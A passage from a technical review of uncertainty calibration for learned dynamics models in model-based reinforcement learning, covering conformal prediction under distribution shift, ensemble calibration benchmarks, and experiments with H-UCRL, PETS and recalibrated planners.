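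Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a circular version of the problem for a self-driving car among pedestrians. The car's plan depends on the size of the calibrated margin around each pedestrian's predicted path. The pedestrians react to the plan, which changes the prediction errors and hence the margin the car needs. A similar circularity arises with a learned dynamics model even if f never changes, because a new β leads to a new policy, which visits states with different errors.

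### When recalibration is a reasonable step

H-UCRL assumes that the band contains f at every state, but its regret argument requires this only along the path the chosen policy actually takes and the path the best policy would take.

Recalibration helps with the chosen policy's path, since every attempt adds transitions from it. If the policy changes only slightly between rounds and the engineer calibrates on recent attempts, the next attempt will resemble the calibration set. The best policy's path is harder to calibrate for, because the data may not include it until learning is almost complete. If the pole has only hung down in the recordings, recalibrating on them can't show that the model underestimates how far a push would swing it.

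Recalibration is better suited to penalties for learning from a fixed dataset, where occasional misses are acceptable, but the path must still stay close to the data.

For Gaussian processes, the set contains the true dynamics because of the norm bound that Sukhija and colleagues, among others, assume, not because of recalibration. The bound restricts f even at states without data, which held-out outcomes cannot do. Luo and Ma's view that calibrated models remain an open question therefore fits the theory better than Curi and colleagues' claim.

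### Weighted calibration for unfamiliar states

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend conformal prediction to shifted data. One approach gives more weight to calibration transitions that resemble the one being predicted. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) credits Tibshirani and colleagues with introducing weighted conformal prediction in 2019 to handle inputs that shift between calibration and use.

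Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, apply it to learned dynamics. They weight each calibration transition by ρ^d, where d is its distance from the planned state and action and ρ is between 0 and 1. They give the planned state a weight of 1 and, because its error is unknown, an infinite score. They divide the weights by their sum and take the weighted quantile of the scores.

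With ρ = 0.5 and 99 calibration transitions at distance 1, each transition has a weight of 0.5. The unknown score has about 2 per cent of the total weight, so a 90 per cent interval is finite. At distance 5, each transition has a weight of about 0.03 and the unknown score has 24 per cent of the total, so the 90 per cent quantile is infinite and the method provides no bound. Ordinary conformal prediction would give a finite interval at either distance.

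The coverage guarantee is

P(f(s, a) lies in the set) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w_i d_i,

where w_i is the normalised weight of transition i. The term d_i is a total variation distance, which measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the score of transition i and the unknown score swapped places. Under exchangeability it is zero, and the ordinary guarantee returns. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are deterministic, so their guarantee concerns f itself and the problem of noise does not arise.

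The formula explains why coverage fails, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate the coverage, because d_i depends on the unknown error. The loss of coverage also adds up over a plan. For a whole path, each step's failure probability is α, plus twice a similar weighted sum, plus an allowance for straying from the planned state. If α is 0.01, the weighted sum is 0.02 and the allowance is negligible, each step may fail with probability 0.05, so the guaranteed coverage over ten steps is only 50 per cent.

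The theorem for whole paths also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the system visits. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a planner that uses the calibrated bounds to choose its path.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) also adapts the interval to the situation, and criticises earlier methods for applying the same calibration whatever the state, action or observation. It uses images to adjust the interval in environments where no one has collected data, which depends on the images carrying information about the error. A camera might distinguish ice from asphalt, for example, but would not reveal a worn motor.

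### Updating the interval during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the interval after every observation and makes no assumption about how the data shift. With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and a learning rate of 0.01, a miss lowers the working value of α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two adjustments balance when one prediction in ten is a miss.

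*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a method of this kind for a safety constraint, because predictions over time may easily violate exchangeability. The guarantee covers only the average over a long run, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider undesirable for safe planning. A 500-step attempt with the cart can include 50 misses and still meet the target rate, even if all of them fall within the second when the pole swings widest.

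The method also reacts only to errors that have already occurred. A planner comparing 1,000 imagined sequences of pushes needs intervals for states the cart has not reached, and most of those states will never be observed.

### Restricting or bounding the shift

A planner can instead stay in the region covered by the calibration data. Nath and colleagues fit an ellipsoid around the calibration states and require all predicted states to remain inside it. These states are compressed representations of camera images, and the guarantee concerns errors in that representation. They still have to assume that errors during control are exchangeable with calibration errors, and they support this assumption by collecting calibration data from randomised attempts with varied starting points and goals. The restriction suits safety tasks better than exploration, which aims to reach states without data.

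*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty set directly. The set consists of all next-state distributions within a given divergence of the model's prediction, and conformal prediction sets that limit so that the set contains the true dynamics of the compressed state with a chosen probability. Here too, the probability applies to transitions exchangeable with the calibration set, which is a much weaker guarantee than containment at every state.

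*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates over whole planning problems. It measures how far the real system deviates from the path that an approximate model predicts, and bounds this deviation for new problems from the same distribution. The planner tends to select paths that look better under the model than they are, and the bound accounts for this because the calibration data include the same effect. Changing the planner or the type of problem requires recalibration.

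Other methods limit how much a new policy can change the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume known limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrians respond to changes in their inputs. They use these limits to calculate how far a policy change could move a pedestrian's path, then add that distance to the calibrated margin. If the margin is 1.2 metres under the old policy and the change could move the path by 0.3 metres, the new margin is 1.5 metres. The method also requires a margin known to be safe for the first policy.

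*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the input space into regions and calibrates each one separately. It assumes a limit on how quickly the error distribution changes between nearby states, then uses that limit and the size of each region to bound the effect of a shift within the region.

In a noise-free system, an assumption of this kind can even provide containment. If the model's error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and a region is 0.1 across, one calibration transition in the region determines the error everywhere else in it to within 0.05. The limit on the rate of change then plays the same role as the norm bound for a Gaussian process, and it is just as hard to verify from data. The assumption would fail at the bumper, where the velocity jumps. Containment also requires at least one transition in every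 region, and dividing each of the cart's four state dimensions into 20 parts gives 160,000 regions for each direction of push.

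## Calibration measured on regression datasets

Calibration on a static dataset can be measured by counting how many held-out outcomes fall inside a model's intervals. Researchers have done this for ensembles since at least 2018, mostly on tabular data such as measurements of wine quality or concrete strength. The true function f is unknown for these datasets, so the counts use observed outcomes, which include noise. They test average calibration and can test containment only indirectly.

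### The calibration error and the calibration plot

Kuleshov and colleagues pick several probability levels p_j. For each level they compute p̂_j, the share of test outcomes that fall at or below the model's p_j quantile. The calibration error is

Σ (p_j − p̂_j)²,

summed over the levels. A calibration plot shows p̂_j against p_j, and a calibrated model gives a straight diagonal line.

The shape of the calibration curve shows how the model is miscalibrated. Suppose the errors are normal. If the model's standard deviation is half what it should be, 26 per cent of outcomes fall below its 10 per cent quantile and 74 per cent below its 90 per cent quantile, so the curve is too flat. If the standard deviation is twice what it should be, the shares are 0.5 and 99.5 per cent, and the curve is too steep in the middle. A curve that stays below the diagonal means the model tends to predict too low.

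The calibration error does not show whether the predicted standard deviation is too small or too large. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the error is 0.11 for the model with half the right standard deviation and 0.13 for the model with twice the right one. The second model is much better for a planner that needs the true dynamics inside the band.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that the score also depends on the number of levels. With 99 levels instead of nine, the first model's error would be about 1.3. They also cite Levi and colleagues' criticism that the score can miss problems in the tails. A model with correct quantiles from 10 to 90 per cent scores zero on the nine levels even if one outcome in 20 lies 20 spreads from the mean. In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network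 Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) avoid the scale problem by averaging the absolute differences over 100 levels, but their numbers are not comparable with the older ones.

### The 2018 results

Kuleshov and colleagues used eight datasets from the public UCI repository, with 194 to 8,192 examples and 6 to 159 input features. They randomly set aside 25 per cent of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over five splits. They compared ensembles of five networks with a single network using dropout, which approximates a Bayesian neural network by switching off random units at each prediction. The table gives the calibration errors on the test data.

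| Dataset | Ensemble | Bayesian network | Bayesian network, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| crime | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| stocks | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.028 |

Recalibration lowered the Bayesian network's error on every dataset, by a factor of 2.4 to 12. It also lowered the error of Bayesian linear regression on six datasets, but raised it slightly on mpg and bank.

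If the table uses nine levels, a normal forecast would get an error of 0.242 if its standard deviation were about a third of the correct value or nearly three times it. The ensemble's predictions had their smallest percentage errors on auto and stocks, the two datasets where its calibration was worst. Its intervals there may have been too wide, but intervals that were too narrow could produce the same score.

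Kuleshov and colleagues did not recalibrate the ensembles, so the table is evidence that recalibration helps, but not that dropout is better than ensembles. Before recalibration, the ensemble had a lower error than the Bayesian network on five datasets and the same error on one. Each ensemble member also outputs its own standard deviation, so we can learn little from the scores about the spread σ of a deterministic ensemble.

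Fitting the recalibration map to the training data did not make the results look better than they were, because the test data were separate. Fitting to the training data probably worked because a network with half its units switched off does not fit that data very closely.

### Recalibrating the ensembles themselves

Kuleshov and Deshpande later recalibrated ensembles of five networks on eight UCI datasets. They held out 15 per cent of the training data, up to 500 examples, for recalibration. They report the check score instead of the calibration error. For a predicted quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the check score is τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. If the predicted 90 per cent quantile is 10, an outcome of 12 scores 1.8 and an outcome of 8 scores 0.2. They average the score over nine levels, and lower scores are better.

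The 2018 method made the ensemble's score worse on five of the eight datasets. The score rose from 3.55 to 5.20 on mpg, from 3.82 to 5.49 on boston and from 0.25 to 0.34 on crime, with smaller increases on yacht and auto. It fell from 0.30 to 0.27 on wine and from 20.0 to 18.3 on cpu, and barely changed on bank. Kuleshov and Deshpande's method, which takes the forecast's quantiles as input, scored 3.53 on mpg, 3.62 on boston and 0.25 on crime, and its score was never worse than the original ensemble's.

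The check score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so these numbers do not show that the 2018 method harmed calibration. On mpg, the mean absolute error rose from 7.66 to 11.8, so the method changed the centre of the forecasts as well as their width. The calibration sets were also small, with fewer than 30 examples for the smallest dataset.

A bigger problem is that the ensembles predicted badly. Their mean absolute error was higher than that of Bayesian linear regression on all eight datasets, and three times as high on mpg. In the 2018 study, the ensemble had beaten linear regression on mpg. The later results may therefore apply more to poorly fitted ensembles than to ensembles in general.

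Dheur and Ben Taieb found that recalibration with separate data improved calibration on most of the 57 datasets they tested, although they applied it to individual networks rather than ensembles.

### Scores that disagree

Whether recalibration appears to help depends on which score is used. Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on bootstrap samples from 16 real datasets and applied four recalibration methods, including the one from 2018. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one score improved by more than 3 per cent while another worsened by more than 3 per cent.

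The scores fell into two main groups. The first group, mostly scores for the whole forecast such as the likelihood, often changed little after recalibration. The second group, scores such as the calibration error that compare stated and observed frequencies, changed more, in both directions. The same groups appeared on ten synthetic datasets without noise, so noise in the data does not explain the disagreement between them.

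To find out which scores to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues distorted perfectly calibrated forecasts. The frequency-based scores nearly always detected the distortion when they shrank every standard deviation by 10 per cent. But when they distorted means and standard deviations by amounts that varied across the data, those scores wrongly indicated an improvement on about half of the datasets.

One of the two scores they recommend is the expected normalised calibration error, which Levi and colleagues introduced. It sorts the predictions into groups with similar σ and averages, over the groups,

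|root mean squared σ − root mean squared error| / root mean squared σ.

This suits the question of whether a single multiplier β can work, because it compares error with spread separately for small and large spreads.

### Ensembles of point predictions

Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared eleven methods for predicting how drug molecules behave in the body. For nine regression datasets, they trained deterministic ensembles of ten networks, each of which output a single number. They kept similar molecules together when splitting the data, so the test molecules differed somewhat from the training molecules.

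They recalibrated the ensemble by adding a constant c, fitted to held-out molecules, to its variance. This gives the 90 per cent interval μ ± 1.645 √(σ² + c). The constant represents noise, and it can widen intervals but never narrow them. They scored each interval by its width plus, if the outcome fell outside it, 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end.

The ensemble's average rank was 6.00, where 1 is best. A single network with constant-width intervals ranked 10.33, but LightGBM, a decision-tree method, ranked 3.56 with the same kind of interval. Intervals that vary with ensemble disagreement therefore don't always beat constant-width intervals around a good prediction. The ensemble's lead over the single network may also come from its more accurate mean prediction. With only nine datasets, Fredsgaard and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the ensemble from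 the best method, an ensemble with dropout, which ranked 2.67.

Each method's result on each dataset is an average of 250 scores. With a single test fold and one random seed, the same method would have come out best overall on this score only 39 per cent of the time, so small differences in older studies with few splits may be unreliable.

Adding the ensemble's spread to the learned noise variance can make average calibration worse. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that a single network had better calibration scores than an ensemble on the California housing data, although the ensemble had the best likelihood. The paper attributes the ensemble's higher calibration errors to the epistemic uncertainty it adds. The learned noise variance already accounts for much of a network's error near the data, so adding the spread can make the intervals too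 wide there. Choosing a model by its calibration on such data could therefore discard the spread, which exploration depends on.

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) reports much larger errors relative to spread. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks with point outputs to predict daily streamflow in 269 river catchments in western Canada. The networks were trained on the same data, from 1980 to 2005, and differed only in their starting weights and data order. On test data from 2013 to 2022, the typical error was about 2.1 times the spread at ordinary flows, 4.3 times for the highest tenth of predicted flows, and 18 times for observed flows above the historical maximum.

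The factor of 18 overstates the problem for a planner. Selecting days with extreme measured flows also selects for large measurement errors, and a planner can sort states only by what the model predicts. Even the lower figures include measurement noise, which the spread is not meant to cover. But the ratio doubled between ordinary and high predicted flows, so a single multiplier could not correct the spread for both. Gallant and Wilson conclude that the correction should depend on the flow.

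Ranking the predictions by ensemble spread put their errors in close to the best possible order. But ranking them by predicted flow alone worked nearly as well, so the spread added little to the rule that large flows have large errors.

Some ensembles' uncertainty estimates need little correction. *A deep learning model for chemical shieldings in molecular organic solids* (2025) fitted one scaling factor for its ensemble's uncertainty and found values close to 1.

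Small ensembles make such factors harder to interpret. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives a corrected formula for M members,

α² = −1/M + [(M − 3)/(M − 1)] × average of (y − μ)²/σ²,

where α is the factor by which to multiply the spread. Suppose the outcomes are normal and behave exactly like predictions from one more member. With five members, the average on the right is then 2.4, because five predictions sometimes happen to lie very close together and make σ tiny. The formula gives α = 1, whereas the square root of the uncorrected average is 1.55. A fitted factor of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that five members are too similar. An engineer who multiplies the five-member σ directly still needs some extra width, since its imprecision is real.

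### Coverage under distribution shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets in three setups. The first was a random split. In the second, the test data concentrated on conditions that were rare in training. In the third, the hard shift, the test data came from conditions with little or no training data. For example, models trained on a power plant's cooler hours were tested on the hottest quarter, and models trained on concrete up to 28 days old were tested on older concrete.

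The table shows the average coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process with conformal multiplier | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
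| Decision trees with conformal constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |

The ensemble's members also predicted variances, so its intervals included an estimate of the noise. Under mild shift, the intervals covered only 81 per cent of outcomes in each dataset's worst subgroup, averaged across datasets. Under hard shift, the ensemble's typical error rose from 5 to 36 per cent of the outcome range.

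The ensemble still gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling might recover some of the lost coverage, but they did not recalibrate the ensemble, so it is unknown whether a scaling factor fitted to the original data would have worked.

The Gaussian process results are the closest available test of that idea. The conformal version sets its multiplier from held-out errors, as described earlier for β. This restored coverage on the random split but raised it only from 70 to 75 per cent under hard shift. Coverage also varied across datasets, from 100 per cent on concrete to 32 per cent on yacht hull resistance.

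Trying more model settings did not solve the problem. Improvements on validation data from the training conditions predicted improvements on the random split and under mild shift, but their correlation with improvements under hard shift was only 0.04. One kernel that looked better in validation cut the conformal Gaussian process's coverage on a ship-engine dataset from 100 to 54 per cent.

### What a random test split measures

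A random split makes test points exchangeable with training points, so it measures calibration under the conditions that produced the data. A large test set can show that failures are rare under those conditions. For example, if a particular failure never occurs in 1,000 independent test transitions, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it affects less than about 0.3 per cent of transitions like those in the data. But a planner can still spend most of an attempt in the transitions where the model fails if the model predicts high rewards there.

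Even this limited guarantee depends on how the engineer splits the data. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect on recordings of aircraft engines, with many rows per engine. When they held out whole engines for calibration, conformal intervals of constant width covered 96 per cent of outcomes on new engines, and 90 per cent in the worst subgroup. When they held out random rows instead, the intervals were narrower, and coverage fell to 90 per cent overall and 78 per cent in the worst subgroup. For the cart, the equivalent of holding out whole engines is holding out whole attempts.

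Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the data along the variable that will change when the model is used. For a dynamics model, this could mean training on early rounds of data collection and testing on the latest policy, or holding out every attempt in which the pole swings past 30 degrees. Such a test is closer to how a planner will use the model, but it still covers only states that some policy has reached.

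## Control experiments in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can run the same control task many times with different uncertainty models and compare the rewards. But reward measures calibration only indirectly. An ensemble can raise reward because the average of five networks is more accurate than one network, because the planner uses their disagreement to find useful data, or because its prediction intervals are the right size. Most experiments change several of these at once.

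### Training a policy on disagreeing networks

ME-TRPO, an early success published by Kurutach and colleagues in 2018, trains a policy on trajectories simulated by a deterministic ensemble. At every simulated step it picks one member at random to predict the next state, so the policy cannot rely on the errors of any single network. ME-TRPO improves the policy with TRPO, an existing learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

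The ensemble also determines when this training stops. Every five updates, the method estimates the policy's total reward under each member. Training continues as long as the new policy beats the old one under more than 70 per cent of the members, which with five members means at least four. When the share drops below that, the method allows a few more updates in case the policy recovers, then collects new data from the real system and retrains the networks.

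Kurutach and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots, Swimmer, Snake, Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They report that it performed as well as the best methods without a dynamics model, with about a hundredth of the data. With a single network, the policy exploited regions where data were scarce, and learning became unstable. Stopping the training early did not solve this, because the network used to evaluate the policy was the same one whose errors the policy had learned to exploit.

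ME-TRPO doesn't compute σ or set a β. It only requires that the networks make different mistakes. If all five miss the bumper at the end of the cart's track, all five will predict high returns for a policy that drives the cart into it. The good results suggest that the most harmful errors usually differed between networks on these tasks, but they don't show whether the spread matched the size of the errors. Some of the improvement came from TRPO, which replaced a less stable way of training the policy.

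### Four kinds of model compared

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of dynamics model in the same year. Their method, PETS, combines a probabilistic ensemble with model predictive control. To evaluate a sequence of actions, it simulates 20 copies of the system, sampling each copy's next states separately from the ensemble, and averages their rewards.

They used four tasks. One was swinging up a pole on a cart, with four state dimensions and one action dimension. Two were reaching and pushing with a seven-joint robot arm, with 14 state dimensions and seven action dimensions. The last was Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 and six. Each ensemble had five networks. Ranked by final performance, the models were:

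1. the probabilistic ensemble
2. the single probabilistic network
3. the deterministic ensemble
4. the single deterministic network.

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart. Chua and colleagues describe the two middle-ranked models as "close seconds", so their order means little.

The deterministic ensemble outperformed the single deterministic network, which is evidence that several point predictions are better than one. But a single probabilistic network, which has no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, did about as well as the deterministic ensemble. This suggests that high reward on these tasks doesn't require a well-calibrated interval around the true dynamics.

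Chua and colleagues also compared several ways of carrying uncertainty forward during planning, the simplest of which ignores it and follows only the mean prediction. The choice among these methods mattered much less than the choice of model, so much of the benefit of the better models probably came from more accurate predictions.

The training loss may explain how a learned variance improves the mean prediction, even in a simulator without noise. The loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a network can assign a large variance to transitions it cannot fit, such as a foot hitting the ground, and reduce their influence on the rest of the fit. Plain squared error has no such weighting, so a few hard transitions can dominate training. Chua and colleagues did not test this explanation.

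Uncertainty helped during planning in some conditions. On Half-Cheetah, a deterministic model performed poorly when the planning horizon was too long, whereas methods that propagated uncertainty remained robust. Their simulated trajectories spread apart over time, so the predicted reward far in the future depends less on the actions and affects the plan less. Uncertainty intervals of roughly the right size are probably enough to produce this effect.

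Chua and colleagues added random disturbances to the actions, with standard deviations of up to 20 per cent of the action range, and found that probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic models. On the cart with 10 per cent noise, consistent performance generally required both a probabilistic ensemble and a planner that propagated the ensemble's uncertainty. These results are evidence for modelling noise, which the spread of a deterministic ensemble does not represent.

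PETS also needed far less data than model-free methods. On Half-Cheetah, it matched the model-free Soft Actor-Critic with an eighth of the data. The learning curves behind such comparisons show the highest reward so far, averaged over ten runs. These curves can never fall, so they hide the attempts in which the planner did badly because the model was overconfident, which would be the most informative about calibration.

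### Optimistic exploration on a pendulum

The interval matters much more in H-UCRL, which plans with the most favourable dynamics inside it. The simplest H-UCRL experiment in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, 2022) uses a pendulum that starts hanging straight down. Each attempt lasts 400 steps, and the full reward is available only when the pendulum is within about 18 degrees of upright and turning slowly. The reward also includes a penalty for pushing, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Doing nothing earns zero, and a small push earns nothing but incurs the penalty, so a planner that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck doing nothing.

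The experiment compared H-UCRL with a greedy planner and an approximation of Thompson sampling. The greedy planner drew next states from a distribution with the ensemble's mean and covariance, and maximised the average reward. The Thompson sampling approximation planned each attempt with one ensemble member. The dynamics models were deterministic ensembles, probabilistic ensembles and Gaussian processes.

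Without a penalty, all three planners learned the swing-up equally well, because random variation in the actions was enough to discover it. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy planner succeeded only sometimes. With 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, with all three kinds of model. This is the most direct evidence from control that the interval of a deterministic ensemble can guide exploration.

The penalty affects the planners differently. Suppose a swing-up incurs a penalty of 10 and earns a reward of 250 if it succeeds. The greedy planner tries it only if the model's predicted chance of success is above 4 per cent. H-UCRL tries it if any function in the band makes success possible, however unlikely that function is.

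Curi plots the first six attempts with a weight of 0.2. The first produced data only from around the bottom, but H-UCRL then planned a path to the top. In the second attempt, the pendulum did not get there with this plan. By the fourth, the pendulum reached the top but did not stop, because there were no data from that region. By the sixth, the planned and actual paths were almost the same.

H-UCRL selects the best case in the band by design, and that case will often be better than reality even if the band contains the true dynamics everywhere. The failed plan in the second attempt is therefore not a sign of miscalibration.

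The success puts loose limits on the width of the band. If the band had been too narrow to allow a swing-up, H-UCRL would have left the pendulum hanging. If it had been extremely wide, the hallucinated control η could have lifted the simulated pendulum without a push, and the planner would have preferred this because the objective does not penalize η. The real pendulum would then have stayed at the bottom until new data narrowed the band there. Between these extremes, many values of β would probably have worked, including some for which the band missed the true dynamics at many states.

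### Robot arms and Half-Cheetah

The larger experiments used only probabilistic ensembles, with five members. Curi gave the robot arm 50 attempts of 150 steps at each task, and gave Half-Cheetah 250 attempts of 1,000 steps. He averaged the results over five random seeds.

On Reacher and Pusher, the arm's reaching and pushing tasks, all three planners did equally well. Curi infers that greedy planning is sufficient there, presumably because of the reward and because the arm has more joints than it needs. The reward in Reacher rises steadily as the hand approaches the target, so a planner can learn which way to move even from a poor first attempt. Tasks like these can reveal little about calibration, since planners that used the ensemble's uncertainty in very different ways earned the same reward.

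The planners' performance did differ on a version of Reacher with a sparser reward. Before penalties, that reward is exp(−d²/0.45²), where d is the distance between hand and target, so it is 0.37 at d = 0.45 and less than 0.01 at d = 1. H-UCRL did best on this task, especially with larger penalties. It also did best on Half-Cheetah, even without a penalty.

These results support planning optimistically with ensemble disagreement, but they do not isolate the effect of the interval's size. Testing that effect would require running H-UCRL with several values of β on the same task. If the reward were the same for β = 1 and β = 5, we could not tell from it which interval was closer to the right size.

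### What the failure of Thompson sampling suggests

Thompson sampling used the same ensembles as H-UCRL and did worse on the harder tasks. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause infer from this that the ensemble members varied enough to give good one-step intervals, but too little to represent the possible paths over a whole attempt. They reason that H-UCRL should also have failed if the one-step intervals had been poor.

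The difference between the two planners makes this plausible. With five members, Thompson sampling has only five complete sets of dynamics to choose from, and the member that predicts the fastest swing in one state may predict a slow one in the next. H-UCRL can choose the fast swing in every state, or even a faster one than any member predicts. In the earlier example, the highest of the five predictions was 1.05 radians per second, but the upper edge of the band at β = 2 was 1.065.

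PETS can also simulate each path with one ensemble member from start to finish. This differs from Thompson sampling because PETS averages rewards across the paths instead of choosing a single member to plan with.

The inference is reasonable if "good enough" means good enough to find a better policy on these tasks, but it does not establish that the band contains the true dynamics. H-UCRL can succeed if the band is wide enough in the favourable direction at the states on the way to the goal. The band could exclude the true dynamics in the unfavourable direction, or at any state the pendulum never visits, without affecting the reward.

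Part of the gap may also arise because H-UCRL explores more persistently. Any method that adds a large enough bonus for disagreement will keep trying unfamiliar actions despite the penalty. This requires the disagreement to be larger in unfamiliar places, but not to equal the error there. Comparing H-UCRL with such a method at several bonus weights would help separate the effect of good intervals from that of persistent exploration.

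### The multiplier and recalibration in H-UCRL

Curi's thesis describes recalibrating an ensemble after training by multiplying the spread in each state dimension by a constant α, chosen on validation data to minimise the calibration error of Malik and colleagues. Curi treats this as equivalent to choosing β. However, the description of the pendulum and robot-arm experiments gives no value for β and doesn't mention recalibration, so it is unclear how wide the bands were in those runs or whether their width came from held-out errors.

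Even a successful recalibration of this kind would give a fairly narrow band. If the errors are normally distributed, the best α makes the rescaled spread equal to their standard deviation. Using α as β then gives the interval μ ± ασ, which contains only about 68 per cent of outcomes in each dimension. If the errors were independent across dimensions, every interval would contain its outcome about 47 per cent of the time for the pendulum's two dimensions, and less than 1 per cent of the time for Half-Cheetah's 17. The errors are probably correlated, which would raise these figures, but the band would still be far from containing the true dynamics everywhere.

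An engineer could widen the band by multiplying the rescaled spread by a further factor of 2 or 3. They would choose that factor based on how much they want to explore, because the calibration error does not determine it.

### Recalibrated demand forecasts

Experiments that compare a planner with and without recalibration test the value of recalibration more directly. Some of the earliest involved managing a shop's stock. In the 2018 version by Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, a planner with a recalibrated model earned $61,690 and one with a deep ensemble earned $60,894. This 1.3 per cent difference is between two different kinds of model, so it is weak evidence of how recalibration would affect an ensemble.

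Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with and without recalibration. They used sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, training on data from January 2014 to May 2016 and testing on the following three months. A network with dropout predicted sales for the next five days. Each day the planner simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders and placed the first order of the best one. It received a penalty of one unit for each item that spoiled and each item that a customer wanted but the shop did not have. They also compared the planner with a fixed rule that kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

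| | Recalibrated model | Original model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Items spoiled | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total cost | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The figures are averages over ten trials. Recalibration reduced the total cost by 18 per cent. Malik and colleagues report an improvement of 14 per cent, which does not follow from these totals.

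With the original model, the planner ordered too little. Unmet demand was more than five times as large as spoilage, although both cost the same per item. This looks more like a forecast that was too low than intervals of the wrong width. In a simplified problem where everything unsold spoils overnight and the two costs are equal, the best order is the median of the forecast, so doubling the width of a symmetric forecast would not change the order. Items in the experiment could last several days, so the width may have mattered somewhat, but a large part of the benefit probably came from moving the median, which a multiplier on σ cannot do.

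The task also avoids the hardest problem for recalibration, which is that a new policy may lead to states missing from the calibration data. This can happen with the cart. In the shop task, the simulated demand came from historical sales, so the shop's orders did not affect it and a new ordering policy faced the same demand as the old one.

### Recalibrating optimistic choices

Malik and colleagues also tested recalibration on a simpler form of optimistic exploration. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees some information, chooses one of several options and receives a reward for that option only. The algorithm LinUCB fits a linear model to the rewards and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, much as H-UCRL picks the best dynamics in its band.

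Recalibration made no significant difference on linear synthetic data, where both versions performed optimally. It improved the results on almost all tasks with real datasets, where a linear model was only an approximation. Both versions still performed below the optimum on the real datasets, because a better interval does not make a linear model more expressive.

This supports recalibration when the model class is too simple. It carries over to dynamics models only in part, because a push on the cart affects the situation the learner faces next, unlike a choice in a contextual bandit.

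Malik and colleagues also looked at steps where the recalibrated algorithm chose the best option and the original did not. In one example, the original underestimated the best option and overestimated the one it chose. This is roughly what one would expect when selecting steps where the original chose wrongly, so the example adds little to the comparison of rewards.

### Recalibration inside the learning loop

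For robot control, Malik and colleagues added recalibration to a version of PETS. The loop works as follows.

1. Run the planner on the system and add the new transitions to all earlier data.
2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the probabilistic ensemble on the training set.
4. Fit a recalibrator to the calibration set.
5. Plan the next attempt with the recalibrated ensemble.

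The planner draws each simulated next state from a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and variance. The recalibrator, a small logistic layer for each state dimension, adjusts that distribution at every simulated step. Malik and colleagues used three of the four tasks from the PETS experiments, leaving out Reacher because they had no published Soft Actor-Critic results for it.

The recalibrated planner compared favourably with the original on all three tasks. The largest difference was on Half-Cheetah, where after about 180,000 steps the recalibrated planner came close to the final reward of Soft Actor-Critic. Malik and colleagues report that this is half the data the previous leading method needed, even though the planner had to set aside some transitions for calibration.

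This is the strongest result in favour of recalibrating a dynamics ensemble, because the planner and the networks were otherwise the same. It is still hard to attribute the improvement to better interval widths, because Chua and colleagues had found that the method of propagating uncertainty made little difference to reward. If a planner can do nearly as well while ignoring the width of the predicted distribution, it is surprising that correcting the width would halve the data it needs.

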